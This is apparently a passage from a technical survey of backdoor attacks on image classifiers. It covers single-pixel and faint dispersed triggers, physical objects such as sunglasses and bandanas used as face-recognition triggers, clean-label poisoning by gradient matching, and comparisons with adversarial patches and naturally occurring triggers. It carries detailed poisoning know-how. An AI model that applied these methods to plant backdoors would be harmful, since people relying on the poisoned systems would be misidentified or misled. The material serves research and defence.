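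For BadNets, one pixel did about as well as an opaque 3 by 3 block, which reached 94.5% on the same dataset. The 98.0% for Targeted Backdoor suggests that the pixel doesn't need a fixed position, at least in small images.

These results don't carry over directly to ImageNet, because one pixel is 49 times as large a share of a CIFAR-10 picture as of a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture. The benchmark includes a dataset labeled ImageNet, with pictures of that size but only ten classes. A single pixel with 30% transparency failed there under every method, with success rates close to the 10% expected from guessing. That test changed both the picture size and the transparency, so the cause of the failure is unclear. The "hen" pixel worked at the same picture size, so a large picture alone doesn't rule out a single-pixel trigger.

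Other results from the benchmark suggest that contrast matters more than area. On the ten-class ImageNet set, BadNets had a success rate of 90.0% with an opaque nine-pixel block, but 11.4% with a 49-pixel block that was 80% transparent. On CIFAR-10, enlarging an 80% transparent block from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the success rate of most methods by less than ten percentage points. Most methods became much less reliable once transparency passed 60%.

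Pang and colleagues also compared a 3 by 3 block with nine pixels at random positions.

| Attack method | 3 by 3 block | Nine scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 97.6% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | 100.0% | 94.5% |

Scattering the pixels appears to help BadNets by 25 percentage points, but the results table doesn't give the dataset or the transparency. Four of the five block figures match the paper's results for an 80% transparent block on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere the paper gives the same five figures for an opaque trigger, which is hard to reconcile with the 94.5% that an opaque BadNets block reached on CIFAR-10. Scattering made a large difference if both shapes were faint. But if only the block was faint, the scattered pixels' 97.6% should be compared with the opaque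 block's 94.5%, which reduces the gain to about 3 points.

Pang and colleagues think scattering the pixels helps because it gives the attack more patterns to choose from when it optimises the trigger. That can't explain the gain for BadNets, which uses a fixed trigger and optimises only the model. Another possible reason is that the filters respond mainly to the edges of a uniform block, since its centre has the same colour as its neighbours, whereas nine isolated pixels produce nine separate sharp peaks.

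### A faint change to most of the picture

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, took nearly the opposite approach. Their trigger randomly raises or lowers each of 124,848 pixel values by the same small amount. On Belgian traffic signs at 224 by 224 pixels, the amount was 3 levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. Each random choice applies to a whole block of 14 by 14 pixels, and one half of the pattern mirrors the other.

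One study trained ResNet18 on 4,570 images in 62 classes and poisoned 5% of the images. Across five random patterns, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 98.7%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The study also tested CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but not ImageNet.

A simple detector shows how such a weak signal can work. Let *t* be the pattern, with *M* entries of +*m* or −*m*, and let the detector multiply each value of the picture by the matching entry of *t* and add up the results. On a clean picture the sum averages zero, because positive and negative entries are equally likely. The trigger adds *m*² for each entry, or *m*²*M* in total. The random variation from the picture itself has a standard deviation of *m*√(*MC*), where *C* is the average squared pixel value, about 21,675 if all brightness levels are equally common. With a threshold halfway between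 the two cases, the detector's margin in standard deviations is

(*m*/2) √(*M*/*C*)

For *m* = 3 and *M* = 124,848 this is 3.6, which corresponds to a success rate above 99.9%. The margin grows with the square root of the number of values, so larger pictures allow fainter triggers. The calculation assumes that pixels are independent, which is not true of real photographs. Adjusting it for the repeated blocks gave a minimum change of 0.12 levels, and Wang and colleagues used 25 times that amount.

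Changing a pixel by 3 levels shifts its normalised value by only about 0.05 units, which would rarely affect which value max-pooling keeps. The network therefore has to add up weak signals from most of the picture, whereas a single-pixel trigger relies on a strong local peak.

### Cases that test the definition

If a white-pixel trigger falls on pure white snow, the triggered and clean pictures are identical, and no network can give them different labels. If the snow has a brightness of 240, the trigger changes it by 15 levels, or about 0.26 units after normalisation, compared with 4.4 for a black pixel. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that white pixels are ineffective in Arctic photographs. Their face-recognition backdoor used a turned-off pixel as its trigger, which would have the same problem in a dark scene.

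*One Pixel is All I Need* (Deng and Zhou, 2024) studied such failures using 4 by 4 squares as triggers. In some failed attacks, the pixels around the square looked much like it. Deng and Zhou think the network had seen similar features in correctly labelled training pictures and had learned not to treat them as the trigger. Adding a border to the square raised the success rate considerably.

They then designed a single-pixel trigger for vision transformers, which are networks that split a picture into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and learn how to combine information from them. The pixel is black if its patch is mostly bright and white if the patch is mostly dark. At test time, it goes in the centre of the patch where it creates the most contrast. On ImageNet, the trigger succeeded on 98.7% of pictures with one transformer at a poisoning rate of 10%, and on 87.3% at a rate of 0.2%. With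 a smaller transformer, it succeeded on 99.4%.

This trigger has no fixed colour or position, but it fits the definition because it changes only one position in any given picture. The network detects a larger area than the one pixel the attacker edits. Deng and Zhou treat the pixel and its patch together as the trigger pattern, since the same white pixel has different effects on different backgrounds.

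A dead pixel in a camera leaves a fixed mark in every photograph. With a 12-megapixel camera, shrinking the picture to the network's input size would reduce the mark to a brightness difference of a couple of levels out of 255. A camera with a resolution close to that input size could preserve the mark almost intact. If the mark matched the trigger's position and colour, every photograph from that camera would set off the backdoor, without anyone editing a file or putting an object in the scene.

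A star in a night sky can have the same effect. The network receives only numbers, so it can't distinguish a star from an edited pixel with the same values. If a picture contains 100 stars, each one pixel wide after shrinking, the chance that one of them falls on a given position is about 0.2%. Stars will therefore rarely activate a backdoor that responds only to that position, but most pictures of this kind will activate one that responds to an isolated bright pixel anywhere.

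Changing a single colour channel at one position also counts as a single-pixel trigger. It alters one of the 150,528 values, so only one of the three terms in the first-layer formula remains. For a filter that responds to brightness, with similar weights for all three colours, this cuts the signal to about a third. But a filter that compares colours may have positive weights for blue and negative weights for red and green. A white pixel's effects on such a filter largely cancel out, so changing blue alone can produce a stronger response. Deng and Zhou found that changing one value was enough for many pictures, but in these attacks they had full access to the model and could try different positions and values for each picture.

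## Physical objects as triggers

A physical trigger is a real object that activates a backdoor when it appears in a photograph, so no one has to edit the image when the model is in use. The attacker chooses the object but does not control the exact pixels the network receives, because the object's appearance varies with distance, angle and lighting. A mug that spans a tenth of the width of a 224 by 224 image covers roughly 22 by 22 pixels, or 1% of the area. At twice the distance, it covers a quarter of that.

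A backdoor trained on one fixed pattern works poorly under this variation. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found such attacks far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differed from training. Some newer attacks include the variation in the training pictures. *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on models that locate objects in a picture, uses a mug at many positions, sizes and viewing angles.

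### Borderline cases

A printed sticker is a physical trigger even if its pattern was designed on a computer, because the attacker has to put it somewhere in the scene. Such patterns can work less reliably in physical scenes than in digital images. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) used a pattern resembling a QR code to attack models that match pictures with text. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time in digital tests and 65.03% of the time in physical ones.

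Sunglasses also count as physical triggers. Besides adding an object to the image, they cover the eyes, which removes some of the evidence a face recognition network would otherwise use.

A toy in the background also counts, since the object doesn't have to touch or cover the main subject. *FlowHijack* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, gives a potted plant in the background as an example. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call triggers "semantic" if they already occur in some ordinary inputs, such as a car in a rare colour, and "physical" if the attacker adds them to the scene. By the definition above, the plant is a physical trigger whether it was already there or the attacker added it. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for such objects already present in ImageNet pictures.

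Reflections and light are harder to classify. The Reflection Backdoor in Pang and colleagues' benchmark has a digital trigger, because software blends the reflection into the image. An object that causes a real reflection in a shop window would be a physical trigger, because the image needs no editing. A projector beam also needs no editing, but it falls just outside the definition because it adds a pattern of light rather than an object. Angle and lighting would still cause the same problems for it.

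Two other attacks work without image editing or an added object. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes earlier work in which turning an object to a particular angle activates the backdoor. In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (2023), the trigger is the faint fingerprint that a particular camera leaves in its pictures, much like the dead pixel discussed earlier. The researchers tested it on 21,500 phone photographs.

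An object that software pastes into the test picture is not a physical trigger, however realistic it looks. Pasting during training does not disqualify a trigger, so the toy at the zoo was a physical trigger even though the training pictures contained pasted rectangles.

### Seven objects on ten faces

The most detailed early evidence comes from face recognition. Emily Wenger and five colleagues at the University of Chicago presented *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* at the CVPR conference in 2021. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors with a phone, taking 535 pictures without a trigger and 2,670 with one. The seven trigger objects were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings.

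The researchers started with three networks that could already recognise faces. They gave each one a new final layer for the ten volunteers and retrained only the last two layers. The poisoned pictures showed people wearing the object and were labelled with the target's name. Each volunteer served as the target in turn, and the table gives averages over the ten runs at a poisoning rate of 25%. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy.

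| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 96% / 90% | 98% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 95% / 92% | 99% / 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 95% / 93% | 99% / 90% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 81% / 94% | 95% / 97% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 98% / 94% | 99% / 100% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 85% / 63% | 58% / 89% |

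Without a backdoor, the networks had a clean accuracy of 99% to 100% and an "attack success rate" of 10%, which suggests that the test included photographs of the target person, who is one of ten. If so, the 58% success rate for earrings on ResNet50 corresponds to about 53% on the other nine people.

The paper's summary is slightly more favourable to the attack than its table. According to the summary, every object except the earrings had an attack success rate above 90%, but white tape reached only 81% on DenseNet. The summary also describes the effect on clean accuracy as negligible. This is true of the sunglasses, but the ResNet50 networks trained with dots or tattoos as triggers misidentified about one clean face in ten, which an owner who tested them would probably notice.

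The Chicago researchers conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15% to 25% of the training data, compared with 0.01% in Chen and colleagues' glasses attack, but the training sets differed greatly in size. The Chicago researchers trained on 80% of their clean pictures, or 428, so a rate of 15% means about 76 poisoned photographs and 25% means about 143. Chen and colleagues used 57, which is fairly close, although the tasks and training methods were different.

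The researchers also tested a weaker attacker, who could poison the pictures of only 10 out of 75 people. The sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. In a few tests with up to 500 people, the researchers report success rates above 95% for the sunglasses and the bandana. The bandana also worked on 95% of stills from new phone videos, filmed in a setting that was not in the training data. The researchers also tested blur, image compression and objects pasted in during training. They tried four defences, which mostly missed the backdoors.

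Ordinary users can set off a physical backdoor by accident because other objects can resemble the trigger. The researchers photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves and masks. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The 26 accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor less often, 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

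That selectivity came from the clean training data. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean pictures, so the network had seen glasses with correct labels. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time.

### Why earrings failed

The earrings often failed to activate the backdoor, and using them as a trigger made the network worse at recognising people who weren't wearing them. On VGG16, raising the poisoning rate to 40% increased the attack success rate to about 80%, but clean accuracy fell to about 75%.

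The Chicago researchers considered size, content and location as explanations. Size seemed unlikely, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. To test location, they began with class activation maps, which show which parts of a picture contribute most to a given label. In a network like ResNet18, the map applies the final layer's weights for that label to each channel's grid before the averaging step:

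*M*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *a*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *a*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of channel *k* at grid position (*i*, *j*), and *w*ₖ is that channel's weight for the class. A high value of *M* means that this part of the picture raises the class score. In the network with the earring backdoor, the high values lay on the face, both in clean pictures and in pictures with earrings, so the area containing the trigger contributed little to the score.

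A map shows only a correlation, so the researchers also moved the trigger. They edited images to place the earring at different distances and angles from the centre of the face, and trained three networks for each position. The trigger worked less often the farther the earring was from the centre. They then compared all three networks with the earrings, bandana and sunglasses on and off the face, moving the bandana and sunglasses to the neck for the off-face versions.

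| Object and network | Success, on face | Success, off face | Clean accuracy, on face | Clean accuracy, off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings, VGG16 | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Earrings, ResNet50 | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| Earrings, DenseNet | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| Bandana, VGG16 | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Bandana, ResNet50 | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| Bandana, DenseNet | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
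| Sunglasses, VGG16 | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |
| Sunglasses, ResNet50 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| Sunglasses, DenseNet | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

The same earring that failed at the ear worked almost every time in the middle of the face, which rules out its appearance as the main cause of the failure. Some off-face triggers did work. Sunglasses at the neck succeeded 100% of the time on DenseNet, and the bandana reached 95%, but in both cases the network became much less accurate.

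The researchers have a plausible explanation for the errors on clean pictures. The poisoned pictures show many different people, all labeled as the target. If the network can't easily detect the object that these pictures share, it can still lower its loss by associating some of the people's facial features with the target. Clean pictures of the same people contain those features too. The errors fit this explanation, since the networks tended to mislabel clean pictures as the target person.

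### From faces to ImageNet pictures

An object near the edge of an ImageNet picture may fail to trigger a backdoor because the central crop can remove it before the picture reaches the network. A photograph with a 4:3 aspect ratio measures 341 by 256 pixels after the usual resizing. The crop then removes about 17% of the width from each side and 6% of the height from each of the top and bottom, leaving 57% of the picture.

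The face results are a weaker guide for objects inside the crop. The earrings had their lowest success rate on ResNet50, even though the averaging step in ResNet networks counts a response near the edge as much as one in the centre. The signal was probably already weak before that step, because the earlier layers had learned from faces and the researchers did not retrain them. An ImageNet network has learned from 1,000 kinds of object in many positions, so its early layers may respond better to an object beside the main subject. The safer inference from the earrings is that a trigger works poorly when the existing features barely respond to it and training can't change them.

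The Chicago study includes a small test outside face recognition, with a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger. The researchers used nine classes: backpack, mobile phone, coffee mug, laptop, purse, running shoe, sunglasses, tennis ball and water bottle. For each class, they took 120 clean pictures from ImageNet and photographed objects from their own surroundings with the sticker, 40 pictures per class. They adapted a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet. At a poisoning rate of 10% (at most 120 sticker photographs), clean accuracy and attack success were both above 90%.

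This test has a weakness that the face experiments did not. All the clean pictures came from ImageNet, and all the sticker pictures came from the researchers' own surroundings. A network could have learned to recognise their rooms or the look of their photographs instead of the sticker. Photographs of the same mugs and backpacks without the sticker would have settled this, but the study reports no such test. The study also covers only nine classes, so it isn't an ImageNet-scale result, even though the network and the clean pictures came from ImageNet.

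Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) report the number missing from the zoo test in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. They altered the weights of a trained 1,000-class ImageNet VGG-16, using a phoenix logo as the trigger. They tested it on 28 photographs of the logo in seven real-world settings, including a notebook, a T-shirt, a microwave, a keyboard and a photocopier. The distance, angle and lighting varied. In one setting the logo stood beside a beer glass, and another picture showed it through the glass.

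The backdoored network assigned 21 of the 28 photographs (75%) to the target class, while the original network assigned none. The backdoored network also labelled all nine clean photographs correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 57% to 87%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several photographs share a setting. Even so, the result shows that a physical trigger can work fairly often in a full ImageNet classifier, and that it doesn't have to cover the main object.

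The attack lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet's validation set from 73.4% to 67.2%, or about 3,100 more mistakes in 50,000 images. A backdoor triggered by the same logo as a flat digital patch lowered it by only 0.7 percentage points. Qi and colleagues found the physical version harder to learn because their detector, a very small part of the network, had to recognise the logo from many angles. The toy backdoor lowered accuracy by just 0.4 points, but in that attack the whole network could adapt during fine-tuning.

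### Correct labels and no object in the training data

In the face experiments, the poisoned pictures were easy to spot because a person checking the data would see one volunteer in sunglasses under another volunteer's name. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024), Dao, Le and colleagues tried to plant a physical trigger without mislabeling any training pictures or showing the object in them. Dao, Doan and Wong published a revised version with new experiments, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, at the AAAI conference in 2026.

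The attack affects one source class and one target class. In one of the animal experiments, the source was "cat", the target was "koala" and the trigger was a tennis ball. The attacker photographs cats with tennis balls but keeps those pictures out of the training set. Instead, the attacker makes faint changes to some of the koala pictures, which still show recognisable koalas and keep the correct label. After training, the network should label a cat as a koala when the picture contains a real tennis ball.

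The most successful version chooses these changes by comparing gradients. Let *g* be the gradient from the altered koala pictures and *h* the gradient from the photographs of cats with tennis balls, labelled "koala". The attacker minimises

1 − (*g* · *h*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*h*‖)

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the altered koalas then changes the weights in much the same way as training on the mislabelled cats would. The method is related to that of Saha and colleagues, who hid a digital patch by matching a network's internal features.

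Dao and colleagues tested this in 2026 on a face dataset with 100 people and an animal dataset with 46 species. The trigger photographs showed ten volunteers with seven accessories, and cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The attacker altered 10% of the target class (26 to 30 pictures, less than 0.3% of the training set) and changed each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. The table compares this attack with two that use wrong labels. "Last layer" means the victim trained only the final layer of an existing network, and "whole" means the entire network could change.

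| Trigger and training | Real photographs, wrong labels | Pasted object, wrong labels | Altered pictures, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, last layer | 99.3% | 72.7% | 95.2% |
| Sunglasses, whole | 99.5% | 17.3% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard, last layer | 99.7% | 85.7% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard, whole | 100.0% | 59.5% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball, last layer | 89.9% | 72.6% | 95.1% |
| Tennis ball, whole | 73.0% | 26.6% | 75.3% |
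| Phone, last layer | 77.9% | 35.0% | 87.1% |
| Phone, whole | 56.4% | 1.2% | 61.5% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Faces were easier to backdoor than animals, probably because accessories always sit in about the same place on a face, whereas the tennis ball and the phone appeared anywhere in the image and at different sizes. The animal results are closer to an ImageNet setting in that respect, but this ResNet18, although pretrained on ImageNet, had only 46 classes.

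Surprisingly, the clean-label attack, which made faint changes to correctly labelled pictures, did better on animals than mislabelled photographs of the trigger itself. Dao and colleagues think that the mislabelled photographs encourage memorisation, while the altered pictures teach general features of the object. Another possible explanation is that the clean-label attack drew on many more views of the tennis ball. The attacker computed the changes from half of all the trigger photographs, about 230 per object for the cats, while the attack with wrong labels used only 27 to 30.

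The test set was not fully independent, since it contained all the trigger photographs, including the half that the attacker had used. When the whole network was trained, the tennis ball's lead of 2.3 points was smaller than the variation between the three runs. The evidence supports the claim that the clean-label attack can match one that uses wrong labels, but not that it is generally better.

Success still depended heavily on how many of the koala pictures the attacker altered. The tennis ball trigger worked 16.5% of the time when 2.5% were altered and 93.2% of the time when 30% were. The attacker also needed to know the victim's network architecture. Changes computed for a ResNet18 worked 81.5% of the time on another ResNet18 but at most 0.4% of the time on three other architectures. Computing the changes on several architectures at once largely removed this limitation, except on a small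 vision transformer, where success reached only 37.2%.

### The same object, a different pair of classes

In the 2024 version of the study, success rates varied widely with the source and target. With sunglasses as the trigger and changes of up to 8 levels, Dao and colleagues measured average success rates between 0% and 98% for five pairs of people. Raising the limit to 16 levels brought all five above 97%. The tennis ball was much less effective at that limit, with rates between 10% and 36% for five target animals. The 75% for koalas in 2026 came from a stronger version of the attack as well as a new target, so comparing it with the 2024 figures can't separate the two effects.

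They also tried all seven accessories on two pairs of people, again with a limit of 8 levels.

| Object | Person 7 as person 3 | Person 9 as person 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Fake beard | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Headband | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Hat | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Sticker | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| Sunglasses | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Face mask | 93.7% | 58.5% |

The earrings failed again, with different volunteers and a different method of attack. But location doesn't explain all the results in the table. Dao and colleagues count the headband as an object on the face and the hat as one off it, yet the hat did better with both pairs. The sticker was useless with one pair and fairly effective with the other. Some of this variation is noise. Elsewhere in the paper, sunglasses reach 51.4% for the second pair under what appear to be the same settings, twice the figure in this table. The researchers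 warn that results can vary sharply between training runs.

Dao and colleagues suggest that an object works best as a trigger when it hides what the network uses to recognise the source class. They tested a network without a backdoor on two people wearing sunglasses. Its average loss was 0.69 for one person and 0.004 for the other, which correspond to probabilities of about 50% and 99.6% for the correct name. The backdoor attack succeeded 99.0% of the time for the person with the higher loss and 86.8% of the time for the other. This fits the explanation, but they compared only two people.

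An attack's success also depends on the target. One volunteer wore black glasses in most of the clean pictures, and a network trained without any poisoning misidentified 26% of the photographs of another person in sunglasses as that volunteer. An attacker who happened to choose this pair of people would start with a large advantage.

### Visible noise and accidental activation

The altered pictures keep their correct labels but don't always look normal. With a hard limit on each colour value, the changes left fine-grained noise that Dao and colleagues describe as clearly visible on faces. Smoother changes reduced this noise. When the researchers amplified the changes, they could see the outline of the sunglasses or the beard, which suggests the network learns the object from these faint traces.

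The researchers measured two kinds of accidental activation, both on faces. In one, the source person wears something that resembles the trigger. Objects similar to the fake beard set off its backdoor 50.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for objects similar to the sunglasses. The researchers chose only three lookalikes for each trigger and call the choice subjective, so these rates aren't a reliable basis for ranking the triggers.

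The beard and sunglasses backdoors were each meant to work for only one person, but they also activated accidentally 12.5% and 13.9% of the time, respectively, when somebody else wore the real trigger. A change to the attack reduced these rates to 3.9% and 2.5% but had almost no effect on how often lookalikes activated the backdoors. The volunteers were ten Asian people aged 20 to 25, nine of them men, so the rates could be quite different in a more varied group.

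## How triggers differ from adversarial patches and learned shortcuts

An attacker can make an image classifier fail even if it was trained on clean data without tampering. Some of these attacks, including one that changes a single pixel, look much like backdoor attacks. The main difference is that a backdoor attacker creates a weakness during training, whereas an adversarial attacker searches a trained model for weaknesses it already has.

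### Attacks on a model nobody has changed

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern that would make a network mislabel almost any picture. With *C*(*x*) for the label the network gives to picture *x*, they wanted a pattern *v* for which

P(*C*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − δ, with no entry of *v* larger than ξ

The method in "Universal adversarial perturbations" builds a pattern by going through a set of pictures one at a time. When the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the method computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern and trims any value above the limit. With a limit of 10 levels out of 255 and a set of 10,000 pictures, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet's validation pictures, depending on the network. A pattern computed for one network, VGG-19,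 also changed more than half the labels on each of five others. The attacker doesn't choose the new label, though the wrong answers tend to fall into a few classes.

These patterns change each pixel only slightly, but the total change is large. In another version of the test, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2,000, while turning a single black pixel white is a change of length 442.

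Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, let the attacker choose the label. They designed a printable patch that makes ImageNet networks answer "toaster", whatever else is in the picture. Let *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) be picture *x* with patch *p* at location *l*, after a rotation or change of size *t*. They looked for the patch that maximises

E[log Pr("toaster" | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))]

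where E stands for the average over random pictures, locations and transformations. Because of this averaging, the patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. When they photographed a banana on a table, VGG16 answered "banana" with 97% confidence. They put the printed patch on the table, and it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues think the attack works because ImageNet networks must give one label even when a picture shows several objects. A network therefore learns to pick out the most noticeable object, and the patch is more noticeable to it than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster worked much less well than the patch. The patch needs some space, however. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) recreated the attack for ResNet-50 with a circular patch covering 5% of the picture, or about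 2,900 pixels.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for a single-pixel change that would alter the label a network gives to one particular picture. The search starts with 400 random candidates, each a position and a colour. In every round it combines existing candidates into new ones and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the correct label more. It needs only the network's output probabilities. On 150 ImageNet pictures, the attack succeeded 16% of the time against AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after an average of about 25,600 trials per picture.

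Causing a particular wrong label is much harder than causing any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, where a pixel is a far larger share of the picture than in ImageNet, Su and colleagues changed one pixel and got some wrong label for 23% to 35% of pictures. When they aimed for a particular wrong label, they succeeded 4% to 6% of the time.

| Attack | Who changes the model | Size of the change | Same change for every picture? | Attacker chooses the label? | Result on ImageNet networks |
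|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | Nobody | Up to 10 levels in every value | Yes | No | 78–94% of labels change |
| Toaster patch | Nobody | About 5% of the picture in one version | Yes | Yes | Banana becomes "toaster" with 99% confidence |
| One-pixel adversarial attack | Nobody | One pixel | No | No | 16% success |
| Single-pixel trigger | Attacker, through the training code | One pixel | Yes | Yes | 99% success |

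The two single-pixel attacks show most clearly what a backdoor adds. Both change only one pixel, but the adversarial attacker has to search again for each image and usually fails, while the backdoor attacker reuses the same pixel and nearly always gets the label "hen". The adversarial attack was tested on AlexNet and the backdoor on ResNet18, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the "hen" pixel had no effect on ResNet18 before the backdoor training.

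### Are patch backdoors worth the trouble?

An attacker who can fool an untouched model with a printed patch may have little reason to tamper with training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov criticize earlier backdoor work on these grounds. They argue that a backdoor with a patch trigger has the same effect as an adversarial patch but a "strictly inferior threat model", because the attacker has to change the model as well as the picture.

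Adversarial patches and blind backdoors require different kinds of access. To design an adversarial patch, such as Brown and colleagues' toaster patch, an attacker needs either the target model or similar models to practise on. Similar models aren't always enough. When Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a phone app whose model they had not analysed, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. A blind attacker, who plants a backdoor by changing the training code, doesn't need to see any model. Keeping a model secret makes an adversarial patch harder to design but doesn't stop a backdoor that is already in the code.

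Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that triggers can do things adversarial patches can't. A trigger can be much smaller, like the single pixel that makes a classifier label an image "hen". It can also switch the model to a different task, as in their face-recognition backdoor. Other researchers had made an unmodified model perform a new task, but their pattern covered almost 90% of the picture.

They also count semantic triggers, which are already present in some inputs, as an advantage. They demonstrated one in text by training a model that rates film reviews to call any review positive if it mentioned the director Ed Wood, and it did so 98% of the time. An ordinary object in a photograph could also be a trigger. The toy robot was no smaller than a printed patch, but it looked like a toy, whereas a toaster patch is conspicuous. Brown and colleagues disguised theirs as a tie-dye peace sign,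 though, and it kept much of its effect.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a theoretical backdoor with the same size advantage. It responds to a change of about *d*^ε, where *d* is the number of input values and ε is a small constant, while natural adversarial examples need a change of about √*d*. For an input with 150,528 values, √*d* is 388, and *d*^ε is about 3.3 if ε is 0.1. This backdoor also requires a secret key, so only the attacker can use it, whereas anyone who learns what an ordinary pixel or object trigger is can set it off.

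In practice, small triggers and large adversarial patches are harder to distinguish. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports small patches that act like triggers in networks trained on clean data, including a VGG16. It calls them "natural backdoors" and argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have a natural equivalent. These are adversarial patches, because nobody planted them and the researchers found them by analysing the models. The small size of a patch that controls a model is therefore not enough to show that an attacker planted the weakness.

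### Shortcuts in honest data

A network can also learn a shortcut, which means relying on an object that has little to do with the main subject. If most training pictures of one animal show it behind a fence, the network can lower its loss by treating the fence as evidence for that animal. This works on similar test pictures but fails when the fence appears in front of something else.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives an ImageNet example in which adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network label the picture "tennis ball". A minor object determines the label, much as a physical trigger would, even though nobody has poisoned the data. The example is mild because the picture does contain a tennis ball, and the network's mistake is to label the ball instead of the main subject. A worse shortcut would produce a label for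 something that isn't in the picture. Not every object works this well, as the poor results with the picture of a toaster show.

Poisoning usually creates a stronger association than honest data does. Suppose an object appears in 40% of the pictures in one class and in 0.1% of the pictures in each of 999 other classes of the same size. The probability that a picture with the object belongs to the first class is

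0.4 / (0.4 + 999 × 0.001) = 29%

In a learned shortcut, the object is useful evidence for a label, but the network still has to use the rest of the picture. If an attacker adds a trigger that appears nowhere else and gives every training picture containing it the same label, the network can classify those pictures from the trigger alone.

### Triggers already in the dataset

An attacker can combine a backdoor trigger with a learned shortcut by choosing an object that is already common in the training images and changing labels so that the model associates the object with a target class. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) presents a method for finding such objects, mainly to spare researchers the months of photography that physical backdoor datasets had required.

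A shortcut object appears mostly with one class, whereas a good natural trigger appears with many, so that the attacker can relabel pictures from all of them. Chain-link fences, for example, appear in ImageNet with tigers, cougars, wallabies, Arctic foxes, pickup trucks and baseball players.

To find these objects, Wenger and colleagues needed a list of everything in each picture. Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million pictures, has an average of almost ten human-checked labels per picture. ImageNet has only one label per picture, so they added labels from another group's recognition model. They used 20 hand-labelled pictures to choose a confidence threshold for that model. At that threshold, the model still listed 14 objects that weren't in those pictures and missed 16 that were, so the ImageNet data are fairly noisy.

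The researchers then drew a graph with a point for every class and a line between any two classes that appeared together often enough, weighted by the number of pictures the two classes share. The most central points are the best candidates for triggers. The researchers tried four standard measures of centrality, each with and without the weights. The simplest counts the lines at a point, and another, called betweenness, counts how many of the shortest paths between other points pass through it.

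The last step is to choose the classes to poison. If two classes often appear together, the network may associate one of them, instead of the trigger, with the target class. So for each candidate trigger, the researchers looked for the largest group of classes that share many pictures with the trigger but few with each other. Finding the largest group takes too long on a large graph, so they used an approximate method. They kept a trigger only if it had at least five such classes, each with 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it.

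They also removed triggers related to people, such as "human eye", because these would activate the backdoor by accident too often. Across all the measures, their lists contain 25 different objects for ImageNet and nine for Open Images. The ImageNet objects include doormats, buckets, wigs and plastic bags, but also some that would make poor physical triggers. A website is hard to place in a scene, and jeans or T-shirts would activate a backdoor by accident almost every time someone wearing them appeared.

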